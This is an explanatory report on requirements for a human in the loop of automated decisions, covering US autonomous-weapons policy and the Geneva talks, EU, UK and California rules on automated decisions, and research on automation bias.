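# Humans in the loop of AI decisions, and how their presence changes who is blamed

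## How did armed forces come to demand a human in the loop?

Weapons that choose a target and fire on it went into service decades before anyone campaigned against them. From 1980 the US Navy fitted its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that, once the crew switches it to automatic, detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires without further approval. The Aegis combat system on American cruisers and the Army's Patriot missile batteries also had automatic modes. The case for these modes was that crews had very little time to react. A missile skimming the sea at a little under the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about half a minute, so a crew that had to confirm every shot could lose the ship before it fired.

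In these modes the human is "on the loop", meaning that the crew watches and can break off the engagement, but nobody authorises each shot. This drew little protest. The targets were missiles and aircraft, the danger zone was the sky around the ship or battery, and an officer decided when to turn the automatic mode on. Mistakes still happened, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

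Armed drones put the human back "in the loop", meaning that the weapon fires only if a person authorises it. When the United States began firing missiles from Predator aircraft in 2001, a distant crew watched the target on video, chose it and released the weapon. The aircraft could not attack by itself. A remotely operated drone can still leave every decision about force to its operator, so not every military drone is an autonomous weapon, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But a remote crew needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, gives this as a reason to want autonomous weapons, which could keep operating where communications have failed. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more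 aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

### The campaign of 2012 and 2013

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It brought the terms human in, on and out of the loop to a wide public, using the last for weapons that select and attack targets without any human input. It also warned that a human on the loop, who supervises the weapon, is in effect out of the loop when supervision is too limited for them to realistically intervene. The report based its case on the law of war, on the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, and on the difficulty of holding anyone to account for what the machine did, an argument the philosopher Robert Sparrow had made in 2007.

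A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. In the same month Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons law, put forward the phrase that has shaped the argument ever since, "meaningful human control". It included "meaningful" so that a person who presses a button whenever a screen lights up, knowing nothing about the target, would not count as being in control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group in 2016, said that meaningful control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user about the target and its surroundings, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and someone who answers for the result. The campaigners were therefore asking for more than a human in the loop, since a weapon system can have one and still meet none of these conditions.

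### Directive 3000.09

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A directive takes longer than two days to write, so this was not a reply to the campaigners. It required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The United States has used that formula ever since, including in the department's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

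US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. News reports have often misread the policy as requiring a human to approve each attack, but its wording leaves room for such weapons at almost every step.

"Allow" means that the weapon must be designed to make human judgment possible. Whether anyone exercises that judgment in a given attack depends on other rules, chiefly the duty of those who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. "Commanders and operators" means that the person judging need not be the one at the controls. A commander who decides to send a weapon into a certain area for a certain hour has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody later looks at a target. "Judgment" covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon,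 so it is broader than approval of a strike. The text does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper that the flexibility was deliberate, since the right level of judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

In the directive's glossary, the department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A rule requiring a human in the loop would forbid such a weapon by definition, but the directive sets out how to get one approved.

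Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on, to destroy tanks. If an operator has picked out a particular formation of enemy tanks for it to attack, the department classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. If the munition may attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a model of tank is too general to be a "specific target group" under the glossary. No one then chooses which tank to attack, and no one has to confirm the strike. The semi-autonomous class is broad enough to include a homing missile that locks on after launch, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view.

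Instead of approval for each strike, the department requires a heavy review beforehand. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service; the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. They must verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further input. They check how the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check for realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures, displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a completed legal review. The directive allows for some error, defining the minimising of failure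 as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as their targets are materiel. This second exemption closely fits the air-defence guns of the 1980s. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or the CIA, which, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad.

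The 2023 revision changed little of substance. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon site, called it "a clarification, not a major change". The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In an annotated copy of the text, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, wrote that this phrase had been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and that changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted the missed chance to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the department had again left the phrase unexplained.

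The formula has some merit. A commander who understands a weapon, has seen it tested and confines it to an empty stretch of sea may have more influence over what it does than an operator who has four seconds to click "approve". But "appropriate" can also mean much less influence than that. The officials who judge whether the level is appropriate belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, and outsiders have no fixed standard for showing that they are wrong.

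### What each side argues

The military argument for removing the human began with speed in missile defence, and it is still strongest there, because waiting for a human can mean losing the people the weapon is protecting. It is weaker for attacks on people or vehicles that pose no threat within the next minute, where saving time gives a tactical advantage but is seldom necessary for survival. Jamming is a separate reason, since an operator cannot approve anything over a dead link. A third is that if one side removes the human and fights faster as a result, the other comes under pressure to do the same. That may well be true, but each side can say it about the other, so it is an equally good argument for a treaty that binds both.

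The argument from accuracy differs in kind because it is about protecting civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued from the late 2000s that a robot need not fire first to save itself, feels no fear or desire for revenge, and might in time comply with the law of war better than frightened soldiers do. The White House wrote similarly in 2026 that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Testing these claims requires evidence, but as A News noted, public information often does not even establish how far a human took part in a particular attack.

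Opponents also base part of their answer on the law of war, which requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Weighing harm against gain depends on the particular situation, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, has warned that this unpredictability makes it hard to follow the rules protecting civilians, though the objection would weaken if the machines improved.

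Greater reliability would not answer the objection from dignity. This view holds that a person should not die because sensor readings matched a profile, without any human having considered that life, and that such a death is wrong even if the machine never misidentifies anyone. People who hold this view and people who hold Arkin's can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the weapon. Greater reliability would partly address the concern about accountability, because there would be fewer deaths to answer for, but it would not make it clearer who answers for those that remain.

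### The talks in Geneva

Governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. The talks have produced principles but no rule that any particular weapon violates. One principle, adopted in 2019, is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

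The largest camp wants binding law, usually combining prohibitions and restrictions. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument in 2026, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Opponents have long argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and nobody disputes that it applies. China fits neither group well. In 2018 it spoke in favour of a ban on use, but its position paper that year described the weapons so narrowly (impossible to switch off once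 started, for instance) that hardly any real system would fall under the ban.

Countries at war do not necessarily oppose new rules on autonomous weapons. Both armies in Ukraine use weapons with autonomous functions, yet Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

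The question came before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of the year. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, diplomats told reporters, and delegates spent the last night disputing a few words until after four in the morning, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

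On 21 November, states agreed on a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it fell short of what Guterres had asked for. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, the month before, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. That is more than the hundred or so in Geneva, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a state can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without wanting it to be binding.

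The consensus rule still applies, so a single government can block a protocol in 2028 just as it could in 2026. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to prepare a separate process outside the UN framework. Governments that had lost patience with consensus negotiated the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions this way. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably begin without them too.

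### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons, and some have explicitly promised to keep a "human in the loop". The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a joint commitment with the United States that year. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

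Governments agreed more easily on human control of nuclear launches because the argument from speed largely favours it. A ship's gun that fires by mistake destroys a missile or, at worst, an aircraft. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy cities, and a submarine force that can retaliate later makes waiting less dangerous. Governments also had the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who correctly judged in September 1983 that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false.

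The American promise extends to actions that inform the president, including at least part of the warning and analysis that comes before a decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader could comply with it and still choose within minutes, based on an assessment that no human had checked. Both are political commitments about how each government will run its own forces, and neither includes any means of verification, so other governments have to take them on trust.

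### The changes of 2026

In conventional warfare, American policy moved the other way in several steps during 2026. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

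Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supplied them to the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), published at the start of October.

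Anthropic held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This demand for a human in the loop is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09. Yet the Pentagon has never claimed that its AI was choosing and striking targets by itself. The quarrel seems to have been more about who may rule out uses in advance than about what the department was doing. The administration's view is that this authority belongs to the law and the chain of command, and that a private company that can withhold a tool in wartime has inserted itself into both.

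The second step came in April, when the military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces choose what to fire at, without publishing the result. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a shift from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

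The same document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible under it for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. The revision, approved weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, adds material on reducing civilian harm, though it is not clear whether it draws on the war with Iran. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help reduce such harm, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to review.

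When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future rather than the present. But the assurance is loose, because the official did not define "critical operational decisions". Ship-defence guns that select and engage missiles by themselves have been in service for over forty years, and the statement is accurate about them only if they do not count as AI or their shots do not count as critical.

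In the third step, on 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against these policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

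The memorandum never requires a human to authorise an attack. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop. Its accountability clause, which keeps commanders and agency heads answerable at every level of command, is mainly about civil liberties and privacy. A commander can be answerable in this way for a decision that no person made at the time, an arrangement that relies heavily on the doctrine of command responsibility.

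The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The Department of War's public list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still dated 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 in a copy from 13 August, and no reissue has become public since. The department may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. Congress should know which, because the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

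NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats worried in June that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into statute, so a deputy secretary could not change them by signing a new directive.

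Meanwhile the department is building an organisation to field such weapons in large numbers. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The budget and acquisition powers Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation. Army guidance of 1 October already calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about scale, cost and speed of adaptation. Directive 3000.09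 governs who must authorise a strike, and its last published version dates from January 2023.

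## Which civilian decisions must by law involve a human?

Civilian law addressed this question through data protection long before the campaign against autonomous weapons. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on a computer-made profile, and a European directive of 1995 gave people a general right not to be subject to important decisions made by automated processing alone. Today's rules differ mostly in whether a human must be involved before the decision takes effect, while the system is running, or only after the person affected complains.

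### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, carried over the 1995 right. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit qualifies. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, an organisation relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

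An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a human before the decision is made, so that the decision is not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. Or it can rely on an exception, automate the decision, and provide a human for those who ask. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, ties the rule to human dignity because the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision.

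Regulators have long required more than a token human step before a decision. Otherwise, a bank could comply by paying someone to click "confirm" all day. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, stressed that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. For reviews after a decision, the European Data Protection Board expects a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added, according to SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems*.

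The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. A consumer refused credit because of his score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and to erase the data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, since any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

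In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The judges relied partly on the fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They also saw a loophole, in a passage quoted by Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision, an agency could determine the outcome and owe the applicant nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Michalsons explained that the judges left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

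The judges looked at how closely the outcome followed the score, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal did not settle the question. But they did not define "strongly" with a figure, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. A loan officer who follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 may be accepting it without checking, or may be carefully checking a score that is usually right. The ruling also means that if the agency makes the decision, the applicant's right to human intervention is against the agency. Its staff can recheck the score but may not know about, for example, a new job that a loan officer could have taken into account.

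### What the AI Act requires of the machine

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems more than individual decisions. It classes certain uses as high-risk, among them judging creditworthiness and deciding whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and it makes human oversight a design requirement for systems with those uses. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

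- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence speaks against it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act does not generally oblige anyone to use these powers in a given case. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop can be enough. On automation bias, the maker must only enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, and people who know about a bias can still give in to it.

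The power to override a system is of little use to an overseer who is afraid to use it or lacks the time. To address this, the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. An employer who gave one overseer several hundred cases a day would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

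The Act comes closest to requiring a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by matching it against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. Police would still need at least one human, because other articles forbid them to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match.

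None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), came into force and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14. Until the duties apply, someone in the EU who objects to an automated refusal has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

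### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The new version, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. It tightened the definition of an automated decision and relaxed the restrictions on making one.

The definition of a solely automated decision now covers any decision with "no meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' earlier warning against token reviews into statute. Any assessment of whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. But the law no longer generally bans such decisions, and an organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to a machine if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.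 Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and to processing that relies on a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interest.

*UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Public Law Project, a legal charity, had objected to the change in evidence to Parliament because it took away most people's right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them. A right to challenge helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to fight it.

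Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and could use that power to rule out a cursory glance or to approve one. The Act already sets a weaker test for the intelligence services than for a bank or an employer, because it is enough that an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked. An intelligence service's decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome.

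The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published in March, gives the most detailed account of sufficient human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. This review has to happen for every person before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

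Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, since the designer works long before any decision about a particular person. Directive 3000.09 is less strict because it allows a commander's judgment made before the weapon has found a target.

The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

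The ICO also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, and reported the results in *Meaningful human involvement*. Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. In one case study the tool marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but read the green applications and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although the same manager's decisions about the green applications were human decisions.

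### California's law on dismissals

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the sponsor's office had promoted SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the United States.

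GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which gives the enacted text, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The statute defines neither term. If the employer cannot corroborate the system's output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on such a system and that a human reviewed the decision. The notice must also give contact details for a human, not necessarily the reviewer, who can provide more information.

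An earlier, stricter version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever the employer used the system's output even to assist the decision, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis. The enacted law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that went into the output, or with other material such as personnel files and witness interviews. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue and the references to "deactivation", the gig platforms' word for cutting off a worker's account. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors now enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

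The word "deactivation" remains in one important provision. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Read literally, this does not shift the burden of proof for dismissals. The same sentence later refers to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so this is probably a drafting error, but an employer's lawyer could still use it.

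### One dismissal under each rule

Suppose a warehouse uses software to compare the number of items each packer scans in an hour with a target of 100. One packer has averaged 78 for a month, and the software recommends dismissing her. Her scanner kept failing for two of those weeks. She told her shift leader, but the software has no record of it. A manager finds her name on a list of thirty and presses "confirm".

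If that is all the manager does, the employer will have broken the California rule once it is in effect, because it relied solely on the system. If the manager also opens the scan log and confirms that the average was 78, the employer might argue that this is enough, since the log is data "used to produce" the output. But the log is misleading about the packer, even though it records the scans accurately. One sentence of the statute requires a human to corroborate "the decision", and the next refers to corroborating "the ADS output". Confirming the average supports the output, but the courts may have to settle whether it also supports the decision to dismiss her.

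In Britain, a glance at the log would probably fail the ICO's draft criteria, because a manager who understood the tool's limits would know that it cannot distinguish a slow worker from a broken scanner. The dismissal would then count as a solely automated decision. That would not by itself make it unlawful under data protection law, but the employer would have to tell the packer about the decision and give her a way to challenge it, at which point she could bring up the scanner. If the software had also counted her sick days, which are health data, the employer would need her explicit consent or one of the narrow legal grounds for leaving the decision to a machine.

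An EU employer has less freedom to automate dismissals. It would struggle to show that dismissing people without human involvement is necessary for an employment contract, and regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to much that their employer asks of them. In practice, it needs a human reviewer whose involvement is meaningful. If an outside firm calculates the score and the manager relies heavily on it, the packer could also cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the firm made the decision. From December 2027, the software must come with a usable way to override it, and the employer must give oversight to someone with the authority to do so. Ordinary employment law also applies.

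For the review to be more than a formality, the manager has to carry it out before the dismissal takes effect, look at the records behind the score, know what the score leaves out, and be free to keep the packer on. Asking the packer what happened is the obvious way to find out about the scanner, though the California text lists witness interviews only as one option. A written reason also helps, because a bare "confirmed" doesn't show whether the manager spent a second on the case or an hour.

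### Why the law wants a person there

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in "Humans in the Loop" (2023) that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They distinguished nine roles for the human, four of which explain most of the rules above.

In a corrective role, the human catches errors, including biased results and cases the designers did not foresee. Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns this role, since its stated aim for oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In a dignitary role, the human's involvement shows respect for the person affected, which is the traditional explanation of Article 22 of the GDPR. In a friction role, the human slows the process down, as California's corroboration step will. In an accountability role, the human can answer for the result.

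The other five roles are narrower. A human may take over or stop the system in an emergency (the purpose of the stop button), give reasons that make a decision legitimate, or help people deal with the system. Some humans are there to preserve a job. Others stand in for human values or serve as proof that somebody has done something about the machine, and even a person who confirms thirty dismissals in a morning can serve as that proof.

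The purposes can conflict. If a reviewer makes more mistakes than the software, a lawmaker who wants fewer wrongful refusals should consider removing the reviewer, while one who cares about dignity may accept some extra errors so that a person considers each case. Crootof and her colleagues warn against assuming that pairing a human with a machine will combine the strengths of both. Ben Green, who studies technology policy, goes further, arguing that people often cannot do the oversight these laws require.

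Slowing a decision down can help people correct mistakes, up to a point, since a manager with a day to think may discover the broken scanner. But a bank that holds every automated loan approval for human review makes creditworthy applicants wait, and if it hires too few reviewers, the backlog pushes them to click "confirm" without checking properly. Delay can also conflict with dignity, since an applicant may prefer an instant refusal followed by a proper conversation to a month's wait for a form letter from a person.

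Accountability fits worst with the others, because a reviewer who controls very little can satisfy it. The rules above put legal duties on organisations, so any penalty would normally fall on the bank or the employer. Inside the organisation, though, blame may fall on a manager who overrides the software and keeps a poor worker, because that is a visible personal choice. A manager who confirms the software's recommendation can point to the score. If the employer disciplines managers only for bad overrides, they will learn to agree with the software, even when it makes errors that the law put them there to correct.

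## Does the human in the loop control the decision?

A warehouse manager who confirms every dismissal the software recommends is a human in the loop, but she may have little control over who is dismissed. To control the decision, she needs information from outside the software, time to consider it, the competence to notice when a score is misleading, and the authority to reject a recommendation. She also needs a workable alternative. If head office has already decided to cut thirty jobs, she can keep one packer only by dismissing another.

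All five conditions have to hold at once, since lacking either time or knowledge is enough to make a reviewer ineffective. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act formally covers several of them. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) particularly stresses time when the AI controls weapons, because a human must be able to override it before the harm happens. He discusses fighter pilots who would each supervise up to five armed drones while flying their own aircraft. If the AI gave such a pilot a list of targets during a battle, she might easily overlook a civilian aircraft it had wrongly tagged as a threat.

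### Why people stop checking

Even people who have the information in front of them often fail to use it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flying task. All the students watched gauges, and half also had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters said that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid caught 59% of the problems it missed, while students with only gauges caught 97% of the same problems. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

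Professionals can also be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

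In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped, but the errors lowered scores despite it. The trial was also small and used written cases rather than real patients. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, so doctors would encounter such errors less often in daily practice, but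 they would not be better at spotting them as a result.

People may get worse at catching a machine's errors as those errors become rarer. Norman Mackworth, who studied radar watchkeeping for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found a related effect in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed the target object 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in only one in a hundred. Someone reviewing the decisions of a very accurate machine is also looking for something rare.

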